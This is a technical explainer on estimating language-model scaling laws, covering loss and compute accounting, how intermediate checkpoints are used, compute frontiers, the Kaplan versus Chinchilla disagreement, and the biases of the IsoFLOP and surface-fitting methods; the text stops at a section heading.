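# Fitting scaling laws across datasets and model sizes with intermediate checkpoints

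## What a scaling law is and what a checkpoint adds

In machine learning, a scaling law is a formula that predicts how well a model will perform from its size, the amount of training data and the amount of computation used to train it. Researchers train a set of small models, measure how well each performs, fit a curve to the results and extend the curve to a model that they can afford to train only once. The models used in a fit normally belong to one family. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2025) defines a family as models that share an architecture and a source of training text, and differ only in size and in how much of that text they process. Most of the literature concerns language models.

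### The quantities

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A token is a word or a fragment of a word. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, split 16.2 billion words of web text into 22.9 billion tokens. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training.

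A training run takes one model from random starting parameters to the end of its training. At each step, the model predicts the tokens in a batch of text, and the training software then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. The training compute, C, is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in the run, where each operation is a single addition or multiplication. Predicting a token takes about two operations per parameter, and computing the shifts takes about four more, so C is roughly 6ND for a model with N parameters trained on D tokens.

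The loss measures how bad a model's predictions are. It is the average, over the tokens of some test text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. Perfect prediction gives a loss of zero. A model that guessed evenly among the 50,257 tokens in Kaplan and colleagues' vocabulary would have a loss of 10.8. At a loss of 2, the typical probability on the correct token is about 13.5%. Some papers report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so "log-perplexity" is another name for the loss.

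The learning rate affects how far the parameters move at each step, and a learning-rate schedule is the plan for changing that rate during the run. Kaplan and colleagues typically trained for 250,000 steps, raising the rate over the first 3,000 and then lowering it to zero along a cosine curve. Such a schedule has to be chosen before the run begins, because the decline stretches over the whole planned length.

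A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's parameters. Engineers save checkpoints anyway, so that they don't lose the whole run if hardware fails. An intermediate checkpoint is one saved before the run finishes. It is a working model, so anyone who has the file can measure its loss.

### The power law and its floor

In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by a fixed factor. For loss, the power law is L = a·x^(−k), where x is N, D or C and the exponent k sets how fast the loss falls. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log L = log a − k·log x. This is a straight line with slope −k, which is why these plots nearly always have logarithmic axes.

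*(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), a survey of 51 scaling papers, traces power laws in learning back to Banko and Brill (2001), who found that errors on a word-choice task fell as a power of the amount of data. Kaplan and colleagues later applied power laws to language models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. Their exponent for the parameter count N was 0.076, so doubling N lowers the loss by about 5%. Their exponent for compute, when used as efficiently as possible, was 0.050, so halving the loss takes about a million times the compute.

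A pure power law cannot hold forever, because it approaches zero loss and no model can predict text perfectly. Kaplan and colleagues expected the line to flatten eventually but saw no sign of it in their data. Later that year, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) saw flattening in models of images and video. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, they fitted a power law plus a constant, calling the constant the irreducible loss and the power-law part the reducible loss. For images of 8 by 8 pixels, the constant was about 3.1. They interpreted the constant as an estimate of the data's entropy, the unpredictability that would remain for a perfect model, and the reducible loss as an estimate of how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones.

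Adding a constant E to the power law, so that L = E + a·x^(−k), makes it curve on logarithmic axes. Its slope there is −k·(L − E)/L instead of −k. The curve looks straight while E is a small share of the loss, but the slope has halved by the time E makes up half of the loss, and it keeps shrinking towards zero. Plotting L − E instead of L makes the line straight again if E is right. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on the theory of deep learning, warns that an error in E can distort the exponent. Henighan and colleagues could not yet get a meaningful estimate of E for language.

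### Size and data in one formula

The form that most later work starts from is that of Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. At DeepMind they trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and described the final losses with

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss. A/N^α is the penalty for a finite model, because even with perfect training, N parameters can only approximate the true pattern of the text. B/D^β is the penalty for finite training, because the model has taken a limited number of steps on a limited sample. Each penalty shrinks as its own power law, and the formula adds them up. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

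Two DeepMind models show what the terms do. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Put into the formula, that gives a size penalty of 0.05 and a data penalty of 0.25, for a loss of 1.99. Chinchilla used about the same compute on a model a quarter of the size, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Its size penalty is larger, at 0.08, but its data penalty drops to 0.16 and the total to 1.94. The real Chinchilla did beat Gopher across a wide range of tests, and the formula has gone by the name "Chinchilla scaling law" since. (Kaplan and colleagues had advised putting most extra compute into size; Hoffmann and colleagues advised growing size and data equally.)

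Neither the constants nor the form is settled. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed part of the data and disputed the published estimates. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different form, whose error was 3.9 times lower than the additive form's on 112 high-compute runs excluded from the fit. A good fit of either form only summarizes the loss over the range the runs cover and does not explain why the loss falls.

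### Why forecasters use these fits

Compute is one of the easier parts of AI progress to project because chip sales and data center construction can be tracked. *AI scaling*, from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that global AI computing capacity doubles every nine months. A scaling law turns a projection of compute into a projection of loss, and some forecasters also relate compute to capabilities. Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model* uses scaling laws to bound the compute needed for transformative AI, which would have dramatic effects on science and economic growth. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses compute to project the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. Assuming that compute also drives algorithmic progress, it projects substantial delays in some cases if compute grows more slowly.

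AI companies also treat loss as a forecasting tool. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can be used to forecast a model's strength after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Loss does not measure what reinforcement learning adds afterwards, which now includes much of a model's skill at science problems and code.

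A trend in loss over time is not yet a scaling law, because calendar time mixes up larger budgets, better data and better methods. A scaling law can isolate the effect of the budget only if the rest of the recipe stays the same. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), from the evaluation organization METR, examines losses that OpenAI published for 13 of its models, all measured on the same sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, so a line fitted to the first period would have greatly underestimated the later decline.

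### Loss against compute

The central plot in scaling-law research shows loss against training compute. Each training run is a falling curve, and each point on the curve is a checkpoint, placed at the compute used to reach it. That compute is 6 times N times the tokens processed so far, where N is the number of model parameters. Kaplan and colleagues drew such a plot in 2020, with a heavy line along the lower edge of the curves. That edge is the compute frontier, the lowest loss any run reached for a given amount of compute.

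The Chinchilla formula shows why loss curves for different model sizes cross. The losses below are the formula's predictions for models with 100 million and one billion parameters, using the constants Hoffmann and colleagues published.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss, 100 million parameters | Loss, 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 3.54 | 4.09 |
| 10^19 | 3.03 | 3.12 |
| 10^20 | 2.76 | 2.61 |
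| 10^21 | 2.62 | 2.34 |
| no limit | 2.46 | 2.04 |

The small model starts with a lower loss because it uses less compute per token. With 10^18 FLOP it trains on 1.7 billion tokens, while the large model trains on only a tenth as many and still has a large data penalty. The curves cross at about 2 × 10^19 FLOP. Beyond that point, the small model's curve flattens because more training can't reduce its size penalty, while the large model's curve keeps falling.

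Checkpoints provide more data points for little extra compute. To measure the loss of one model size at an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of its token budget, a team could train four separate models, but this would take nearly twice as much compute as the longest run alone. Saving three checkpoints during the longest run instead requires only some extra disk space and the time to test them. Li and colleagues note that for some studies, using checkpoints is the only way to get enough points for a reliable fit within budget. The collection that Choshen and colleagues assembled from published work includes losses measured at 1.9 million training steps across 485 models.

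It is less clear whether the extra points are equivalent to finished runs. A billion-parameter model a quarter of the way through a 100-billion-token run has the same N, D and C as a model of the same size that has finished a 25-billion-token run. But the first model is still training at a high learning rate, while the second has completed its schedule. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the unfinished model's loss is higher than a full run of the shorter length would reach. Choshen and colleagues accept that the two kinds of model "generally differ", but they use checkpoints anyway as "cheap substitutes" and treat whether the predictions suffer as an empirical question.

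Loss is also hard to compare between runs trained on different data, because it depends heavily on the test text. Chinchilla's own loss is 0.337 bits per byte on code from GitHub and 0.675 on one large collection of books, but this doesn't mean the model is twice as good at programming. If each run is scored on text like its own training data, the curves therefore have different floors. Scoring every run on one fixed text removes that problem, but it gives an advantage unrelated to compute to runs whose training data happens to resemble the test. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models on public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025. They decided they could not compare the models by loss and used benchmark questions instead, which gave noisier results.

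Some evidence suggests otherwise. Kaplan and colleagues tested their models on books, Wikipedia and other text that they had not trained on, and found that the loss was higher by a roughly constant amount, with nearly the same exponent. But all of those models were trained on a single dataset, so the result only covers changes in the test data. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis with models trained on C4, a collection of web text, and on GitHub code, and found almost the same optimal split of compute between model size and data each time. Two datasets can still have the same optimal split but give quite different losses for the same compute.

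## Placing runs of different sizes on one compute axis

To draw the compute frontier, researchers count the FLOP spent to reach each checkpoint, estimate every run's loss at a shared set of compute budgets, and keep the lowest loss at each budget. The sizes of the models that reached those losses indicate how large a model to train on a given budget. Mistakes in this procedure can lead developers to spend large training budgets on models of the wrong size. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) write in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* that Kaplan and colleagues' advice to put most extra compute into larger models influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that models of that generation were far too large for the data they had.

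### Counting the FLOP

Nearly all the models in this literature are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a vector of d numbers, where d is the model's width, and passes it through a stack of layers. Most of the arithmetic is multiplying these vectors by matrices of parameters. In the design that Kaplan and colleagues used, each layer has an attention part and a feedforward part. The attention part carries information between tokens and has four d-by-d matrices. The feedforward part works on each token separately and has two d-by-4d matrices. Each layer therefore has 4d² + 8d² = 12d² parameters, and a model with n layers has N = 12nd².

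Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a forward pass through a network with N parameters takes 2N FLOP per token. At each matrix, the backward pass calculates how the loss depends on the matrix's parameters, which is used to update them, and how it depends on the matrix's inputs, which the layer below needs for its own calculation. Each of these calculations takes about as much compute as the forward multiplication, so the backward pass adds 4N. The total is 6N FLOP per token, so training on D tokens takes C = 6ND FLOP.

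For a checkpoint, D is the number of steps so far times the tokens per batch. With 524,288 tokens per batch, the batch size Kaplan and colleagues used, a model with 100 million parameters has processed 5.2 billion tokens by step 10,000 and used 3.1 × 10^18 FLOP.

The approximation works well for mid-sized models. Hoffmann and colleagues counted the operations in detail for models from 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters and got between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND. An error of the same factor for every model would not affect the exponents, because it would shift all the curves sideways equally on a logarithmic axis. Errors that vary with model size are worse because they change the frontier's slope. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) deliberately distorted the parameter counts of the Chinchilla models in four ways. The main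 results held under sizable distortions, but additive and systematic errors affected them most. For example, adding a fixed number of parameters to every model can double a small model's count while barely changing a large one's.

### Small models, long contexts and repeated data

Besides its layers, a model has an embedding table, which holds a vector for each token in the vocabulary, and an output layer, which turns the final vector into a score for every possible next token. Looking up a vector takes almost no compute, but the output layer is a full matrix multiplication, with d parameters for each token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left both out of N and C because models of different depths then fell on a single trend.

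Leaving the output layer out of the compute count matters most for small models, where the vocabulary is large relative to the rest of the model. The smallest model that Porian and colleagues trained has three layers, a width of 96 and a vocabulary of 50,432 tokens. Its layers hold 0.33 million parameters and its output layer holds 4.84 million, so a count without the output layer omits 93.5% of the compute and places the model's curve at about one-sixteenth of its actual compute. For their largest model, with 901 million parameters, the same count omits only 8.4%.

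Long contexts cause a different error. Attention compares each token with the earlier tokens in the context, the stretch of text that a model can use at once. These comparisons use no parameters, so 6ND leaves them out. In a model with n layers of width d, a context of c tokens adds about 6ncd FLOP per token during training. Dividing by 6N, which is 72nd², shows that the comparisons add c/(12d) of the compute that 6ND counts. At Chinchilla's width of 8,192, a context of 2,048 tokens adds 2%, a context of 128,000 tokens adds 130%, and a context of a million tokens adds about ten times the compute that 6ND counts. Li and colleagues warn that the approximation may fail for models with contexts in this range.

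At short contexts, leaving attention out of the compute count causes a modest error that is fairly even across model sizes. In Porian and colleagues' models, attention adds 11% to the compute at the smallest size, about 21% in the middle of the range and 10% at the largest. Including it hardly changed their scaling exponents.

D counts repeated tokens the same as new ones. A second pass over the same text takes as much compute as the first, so the checkpoint's place on the compute axis is still correct. But the model learns less from text it has already seen, so two checkpoints with the same N and D can have different losses. Repetition also makes the training loss underestimate the test loss, since the model may have memorized some of the text. Hoffmann and colleagues avoided this by fitting only runs that stopped within one pass, so they could use the training loss as an estimate of the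 test loss. A full-length run by Kaplan and colleagues processed 131 billion tokens from a dataset of 23 billion, nearly six passes, but they measured loss on separate test text.

Li and colleagues found that 15 of the 51 papers they surveyed do not describe how they counted parameters or FLOP. When Li and colleagues refitted Porian and colleagues' runs with embeddings excluded from the parameter count N, the predicted best sizes changed substantially, and the gap widened at larger scales. Excluding embeddings only from the FLOP count made little difference to that fit.

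### Reading the loss at a chosen budget

Checkpoints from different runs rarely fall at the same amount of compute. If engineers save one every 1,000 steps, a billion-parameter model uses ten times as much compute between checkpoints as a 100-million-parameter model. Researchers therefore choose a list of compute budgets and estimate each run's loss at those budgets from the nearest measurements.

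Porian and colleagues set 12 compute budgets in advance, each double the last, from 1.25 × 10^16 to 2.56 × 10^19 FLOP, and tested each model on 160 million held-out tokens as soon as it passed a budget. For some analyses they had only the training loss, which fluctuates from batch to batch, so they smoothed it by averaging over a window that extended 5% of the steps so far on either side. They then interpolated linearly between the logarithms of the two losses nearest the budget. If no step lay within 10% of the budget, they discarded the reading.

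Checkpoints that are too far apart give misleading readings, because a loss curve sags below the straight line between any two of its points. The formula that *Chinchilla Scaling* refitted to Hoffmann and colleagues' runs shows by how much:

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

For a billion-parameter model, the formula gives a loss of 3.24 at 6 × 10^18 FLOP and 2.63 at 6 × 10^19. A straight line between those points on logarithmic axes gives 2.92 at the midpoint, 1.9 × 10^19 FLOP, while the formula gives 2.87. This error of 0.05 is large because the losses of neighboring model sizes often differ by less. With checkpoints a factor of two apart, the error falls to 0.004.

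The constants in the formula describe finished runs, so the curve of a single long run would lie somewhat higher until its end.

### Taking the lowest loss

Hoffmann and colleagues built a frontier in what they called Approach 1. They trained models from 70 million to 10 billion parameters, each size four times, with schedules whose lengths differed by up to a factor of 16. They smoothed and interpolated the training-loss curves, then found the run with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 budgets. Every winning point gave a model size and a number of tokens, and power laws fitted to these points had exponents of 0.50 for both. (Their other two approaches, which fit a parabola at each budget or one surface to all the final losses, gave 0.49 and 0.46 for model size.)

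Approach 1 uses whole training curves, but every point on its frontier came from the last 15% of a run. At any given compute budget, a run that was about to end had a lower loss than a longer run that was still partway through, because the shorter run's learning rate had already fallen.

In the refitted formula, the model size on the frontier changes with the compute budget. The last two columns of this table give the model size with the lowest predicted loss at each budget, and that loss.

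| Compute (FLOP) | Loss, 100 million parameters | Loss, 1 billion parameters | Best size | Loss at best size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10^18 | 3.07 | 3.24 | 200 million | 3.03 |
| 1.5 × 10^19 | 2.94 | 2.94 | 320 million | 2.85 |
| 6 × 10^19 | 2.81 | 2.63 | 660 million | 2.62 |
| 6 × 10^21 | 2.65 | 2.26 | 7 billion | 2.17 |

The refitted constants move the crossing from about 2 × 10^19 to about 1.5 × 10^19 FLOP. At that point, the smaller model has trained on about 240 tokens per parameter and the larger on about 2.4. A model with 320 million parameters would reach a loss 0.09 lower than either with the same compute. A frontier drawn from these two sizes alone would have a bump at the crossing, where the best size would appear to jump tenfold. Real studies therefore need closely spaced sizes. Porian and colleagues trained 16, each roughly 1.4 times as large as the last.

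### Why Kaplan and Hoffmann disagreed

Kaplan and colleagues' models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, excluding embeddings. Nearly all trained with the same batch size and schedule. In these runs, the best model size for a compute budget C grew as C^0.88. But large batches waste compute early in training, when a model could learn almost as much per step from fewer tokens. Kaplan and colleagues corrected for this by estimating how much compute each run would have needed with a very small batch. Against this adjusted compute, the best model size grew as C^0.73 and the number of tokens as C^0.27.

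With a thousand times more compute, Kaplan's exponent of 0.73 for model size implies a model 155 times larger trained on 6.5 times as many tokens, while Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent of 0.50 implies scaling both by about 32. Hoffmann and colleagues tested the two recommendations at 10^21 FLOP by training one model with 4.74 billion parameters, close to Kaplan's optimum, and one with 2.80 billion, close to their own. The smaller model had the lower final loss.

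Hoffmann et al. attributed the disagreement partly to the learning-rate schedule. Kaplan et al. used a schedule of about 130 billion tokens whatever the budget, and Hoffmann et al. argued that the higher loss of runs that had not finished their schedule made short training look less effective than it is. They also noted that the frontier curves slightly, and that many of Kaplan et al.'s models had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of their own had more than 500 million.

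Porian and colleagues tested the explanation about schedules by reproducing Kaplan and colleagues' procedure and then correcting it piece by piece, using over 900 training runs on two web datasets. These are the results on RefinedWeb, the larger of the two.

| Setup | Exponent for best model size | Tokens per parameter at the best size |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's procedure | 0.835 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Output layer counted | 0.706 | 9 to 232 |
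| Warmup shortened | 0.602 | 7 to 50 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each budget | 0.571 | 10 to 39 |
| Optimizer tuned for each size, no decay | 0.497 | 14 to 16 |

Counting the output layer lowered the exponent relating the best model size to compute by 0.13. Leaving the layer out understates the size and compute of small models by the same factor, which widens the range of both. If the best size grows 10-fold while compute grows 100-fold, the true exponent is 0.5. If the omission widens both ranges by another factor of 10, the best size appears to grow 100-fold while compute grows 1,000-fold, and the exponent becomes 0.67.

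The learning rate rises during warmup, at the start of training. Kaplan and colleagues used a warmup of 3,000 steps, or 1.57 billion tokens. At low compute budgets, the best runs ended before the warmup did or soon after. Small models needed extra tokens to get past it, so the best model for a low budget came out too small, and the best size seemed to grow too fast with compute. When Porian and colleagues shortened the warmup to one token per parameter, the exponent fell by another 0.10.

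They then gave every combination of model size and budget its own learning-rate schedule, which decayed to 1% of the peak by the end of training. If Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation were right, this should have closed most of the remaining gap, but the exponent fell only from 0.602 to 0.571.

Tuning the optimizer, the rule that turns each batch into changes to the parameters, closed the gap. With Kaplan and colleagues' batch size, the best small models trained for only a few hundred steps. Porian and colleagues ran 642 short experiments to find good settings for models of different sizes. They used batches of 20 sequences and a learning rate of 0.013 for their smallest model, and batches of 640 sequences and a rate of 0.0024 for their largest. For small batches, they also had to lengthen the period over which the optimizer averages the size of recent changes. With these settings, the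 exponent was 0.497, and the best size predicted for Chinchilla's compute budget was within 15% of Chinchilla's actual size.

These tuned runs kept the learning rate constant after warmup, so recovering Hoffmann's exponent does not require learning-rate decay. However, models trained with decay reached clearly lower losses, and the gap grew with compute. A frontier built from checkpoints without decay can therefore give the right model size but losses that are too high.

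The constant learning rate also reduced the experiment's total compute from 2.99 × 10^20 to 1.54 × 10^20 FLOP, because one run could provide a measurement at every compute budget it passed.

As a check, Porian and colleagues kept the tuned optimizer but restored the long warmup and left the output layer out of the compute count. The exponent rose to 0.717, close to the 0.73 that Kaplan and colleagues got after correcting for batch size. On the second dataset, OpenWebText2, the exponent similarly fell from 0.864 to 0.518 over the full series of corrections.

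Porian and colleagues tuned the optimizer on runs of 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues recommend, which could have biased their result toward that recommendation. They estimated that ideal tuning at every ratio would shift the exponent by less than 0.032. Repeated data may explain the exponent of 0.578 that the AI company DeepSeek had reported on OpenWebText2. That dataset holds only about 30 billion tokens, and Porian and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's runs went through it more than once. Some of their own larger runs on the dataset may have trained on the same text up to four times because of a software fault.

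Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion about the output layer mostly by calculation. They rewrote the Chinchilla formula in terms of non-embedding parameters and used it to generate artificial training curves for 20 models, ranging from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion. The frontier of these curves had an exponent of 0.74 with the original constants and 0.78 with the refitted ones. The same formula can therefore produce both Kaplan's and Chinchilla's results, depending on which parameters are counted and how small the models are.

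They also trained five real models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they excluded embeddings. Removing the decay from the schedule made little difference, as in Porian and colleagues' experiments, but using one learning rate for every size raised the exponent from 0.49 to 0.58.

Pearce and Song conclude that parameter counting and small scale explain most of the disagreement. Porian and colleagues' account is more convincing because it also explains the unadjusted exponent of 0.88 and is based on experiments that used about a thousand times more compute. In their reproduction, the long warmup, which Pearce and Song did not consider, mattered almost as much as the output layer.

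### How the choice of runs shapes the frontier

Even if compute is counted perfectly, a frontier depends on which model sizes are included. In the table of predicted losses above, the best model at 6 × 10^21 FLOP has 7 billion parameters and a loss of 2.17. If the largest model had only 1 billion parameters, the best loss would be 2.26, and a researcher might mistake the limited range of model sizes for a slowdown in scaling. The measured frontier is also too high at low budgets if the smallest model is too large. Porian and colleagues guarded against this by adding random noise to their losses many times and finding the best model size each time. If more than half of the results fell on the largest or smallest model, they left that budget out of the fit.

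The frontier's slope also changes along its length. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted separate lines to the lowest, middle and highest thirds of their frontier, and each line gave different predictions. The best model size grew more slowly at high budgets, so they warned that their power law might still overestimate the best size for very large models. When Li and colleagues refitted several sets of runs using only models of up to about 100 million parameters, the predicted best ratio of tokens to parameters changed a lot.

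Fitting at small scale can distort the exponent for loss as well as the one for model size. Kaplan and colleagues fitted the frontier's loss with a pure power law and got an exponent of 0.057. Pearce and Song fitted the same form to their artificial curves and got 0.066 to 0.069. But the formula that generated those curves has an exponent of 0.155 or 0.178, depending on the constants, once the irreducible loss is subtracted and all parameters are counted. Over the range of sizes that Kaplan and colleagues studied, the pure power law fits well enough that the problem would not be visible in the plot.

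The fit also depends on the range of tokens per parameter in the runs. Li and colleagues fitted one formula only to runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter and another only to runs with at least 22, so both fits excluded the usual recommendation of 20. Above 10^22 FLOP, the first fit put the best ratio below 18 and the second put it above 22. A study therefore needs runs on both sides of the best ratio at every budget, including the largest, where each extra run uses the most compute. Very short runs can also be a problem. In Hoffmann and colleagues' data, five models with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter had losses up to 70% higher than others with similar compute, and nobody has explained why.

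## Fitting a formula to the losses

A compute frontier shows the best model size only at budgets where someone has already trained models. To plan a larger run, researchers fit a formula to the measured losses and extrapolate it. The two most common methods are the other two that Hoffmann and colleagues used. Approach 2 fits a parabola at each budget, and Approach 3 fits one formula to all the final losses.

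### A parabola for each budget

An IsoFLOP curve plots loss against model size for runs that all used the same compute. Approach 2 turns a set of these curves into a rule for the best size:

1. Choose a compute budget C and a range of model sizes. A model of size N then gets D = C/(6N) tokens, so larger models train on less text.
2. Train each model with a learning-rate schedule that ends when its tokens run out, and record the final loss.
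3. Fit the parabola L = p(log N)² + q·log N + r to the losses. Its lowest point, at log N* = −q/(2p), is the estimate of the best size N*.
4. Repeat for other budgets and fit a straight line to log N* against log C. The slope is the exponent with which the best size grows, and the intercept sets the level.

Hoffmann and colleagues used nine budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP and models of up to 16 billion parameters. Every curve had a clear minimum, and the slope was 0.49.

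Every step can be solved by ordinary regression, so the method needs no starting guesses. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Microsoft and Amazon among the method's users. But fitting nine parabolas and a line takes 29 fitted numbers, and the result is only a rule for choosing model size, which does not predict the loss.

### One surface for all the runs

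Approach 3 fits the five constants in L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β to all the final losses. Hoffmann and colleagues compared the logarithms of the predicted and measured losses, so a 1% error counts equally at high and low losses.

They did not search for A, B and E directly. They wrote them as exp(a), exp(b) and exp(e), which gives

ln L = ln[exp(a − α·ln N) + exp(b − β·ln D) + exp(e)]

This expression is called a log-sum-exp. It keeps all three terms positive, since an exponential can't be negative. It also brings the constants closer together in size, so that 482 for A and 2,085 for B, for example, become 6.2 and 7.6.

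The fit minimizes the Huber loss, which squares small errors but grows only in proportion to large ones. This limits how much a single bad run can change the fit. Hoffmann and colleagues set the boundary between small and large errors at 0.001, or an error of about 0.1%. Lowering the boundary made no difference, but raising it made the formula follow the low-compute runs too closely and predict larger, held-out runs poorly.

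An optimizer that starts from one guess and improves it in small steps may stop in a local minimum, where every small change makes the fit worse but a better fit exists elsewhere. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore ran the optimizer from each point in a grid of 4,500 combinations of the five constants and kept the best fit.

### The best split of a budget

Once the constants are known, calculus gives the best model size for any budget. Replacing D with C/(6N) leaves a formula in N alone:

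L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·(6N/C)^β

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to N is zero. Multiplying that condition by N gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At this point, adding 1% to the model size lowers the loss by as much as adding 1% to the data. Solving for N gives

N* = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)) · (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

The best size N* therefore grows as C^(β/(α+β)), and the best number of tokens D* grows as C^(α/(α+β)). E does not affect either one. If β is larger than α, the data penalty shrinks faster than the size penalty, so size should grow faster than data as the compute budget grows. If α and β are equal, size and data both grow as the square root of compute.

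### What went wrong in the original fit

Small errors in the constants can change the recommendation a lot. This table applies the allocation formula to Chinchilla's compute budget, 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, with three sets of constants.

| Constants | Exponent for best size | Best size | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published, rounded | 0.452 | 32 billion | 93 |
| Published, unrounded | 0.456 | 41 billion | 59 |
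| Refitted | 0.513 | 73 billion | 18 |

The real Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, because its designers relied on the other two approaches. The refitted constants come from *Chinchilla Scaling*, a replication by Epoch AI. Epoch AI took its data from a chart in Hoffmann and colleagues' paper, where each run is a dot whose position gives the model's size and compute and whose color gives the loss. It read the coordinates from the image file and matched the colors to a scale of 256 shades. This recovered 245 of the more than 400 runs, with losses accurate to about 0.01. The main fit leaves out the five runs with the fewest tokens per parameter.

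Rounding caused most of the mismatch between the published formula and these runs. The paper gives β as 0.28, but comments in its source files give 0.2849. At 100 billion tokens, rounding β down to 0.28 raises the data penalty by about 13%.

The unrounded constants were also wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues' code averaged the Huber losses over the runs instead of adding them. The average was so small that the optimizer's stopping rule ended the search before it reached the best fit.

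The same fault made the published confidence intervals far too narrow. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated them by bootstrapping, refitting the formula to many random samples of the runs to see how much the constants varied. Because the optimizer stopped early each time, the constants barely moved from their starting values. The 80% interval for the exponent of the best size ran from 0.454 to 0.455. The interval in *Chinchilla Scaling* is about 50 times as wide, and getting one as narrow as the published interval would have taken about 600,000 training runs.

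Refitting raised E from 1.69 to 1.82 and β from 0.28 to 0.37, which made Approach 3 agree with the other two approaches. At 10^26 FLOP or more, the refitted formula is still consistent with an optimal ratio anywhere from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. Individual constants can also change a lot while the exponent for the best model size barely changes. Adding the five excluded runs back raises B from 2,085 to 12,530 but only moves the exponent from 0.513 to 0.512.

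### Why parabolas mislead

Czech and colleagues tested Approach 2 on noise-free losses calculated from formulas with known constants. They used five compute budgets from 10^17 to 10^21 FLOP and, at each budget, 15 model sizes spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale around the true optimum. When α and β were equal, Approach 2 recovered the slope and intercept almost exactly. With the published Chinchilla exponents of 0.34 and 0.28, the slope was still right but the intercept was wrong.

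Fitting a parabola to an IsoFLOP curve misplaces the optimum because a parabola is symmetric and the curve isn't. When α is larger than β, the loss rises more steeply toward small models than toward large ones, so the best-fitting parabola has its lowest point slightly too far toward the large models. If the grid of sizes extends a distance h on either side of the optimum in ln N, the shift is roughly (α − β)h²/10. This doesn't depend on the compute budget, so every point on the final line moves by the same amount and the slope is unchanged.

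The error in the intercept was 0.3% with model sizes from half to twice the optimum, and 4.1% with sizes from one-sixteenth to 16 times the optimum. Since the intercept is a logarithm, the wider grid gave 5.1% too few tokens at every budget. When α was three times β, the same grid gave 23% too few.

A narrow grid avoids this error but is more sensitive to being off-center, which happens often because researchers have to choose the model sizes before they know where the minimum is. When Czech and colleagues centered their grids on three times the optimal number of tokens, the narrowest grid did worst because few of its points were near the minimum. If the grid is off-center by the same factor at every compute budget, only the intercept is wrong. If it drifts further off-center as compute grows, the slope is wrong too, and the error grows with extrapolation.

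Czech and colleagues also applied both approaches to losses they read off a chart in Meta's paper on Llama 3, whose largest model was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. At that budget, Approach 2 gave a token count about 60% higher than Approach 3 did. If the Approach 3 formula is right, following Approach 2 would waste 6.5% of the compute, because a better split could reach the same loss with that much less.

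The 60% is a disagreement between two fits, as nobody trained the alternative model. The noise-free bias explains little of it. The fitted α and β for Llama 3 are nearly equal, and Czech and colleagues found only 0.2% waste when they simulated runs from the fitted formula with a narrow grid that drifted off-center by up to a factor of three.

Most of the disagreement came from the runs in the dataset. Czech and colleagues removed statistical outliers and points that were much further from the minimum on one side than on the other. They also dropped whole budgets where the parabola opened downward or was too flat to distinguish from a straight line. After this filtering, the two methods nearly agreed, and almost all the estimated waste disappeared. The same steps helped less with Hoffmann and colleagues' runs, where the estimated waste fell from 37.9% to 12.5%.

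IsoFLOP curves are so flat at the bottom that their minima are hard to locate. At Chinchilla's compute budget, the refitted Chinchilla formula predicts that training on 60% more tokens than the optimum, with a correspondingly smaller model, raises the loss by only 0.002. Losses in real IsoFLOP experiments typically scatter by 0.01 to 0.05. A few badly placed points can therefore move the fitted minimum a long way, though the mistake may waste little compute.

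Approach 2 also uses noisy data less efficiently than Approach 3. In simulations with equal exponents and perfectly centered grids, its estimates of the exponent had about eight times the variance.

### Searching over two constants instead of five

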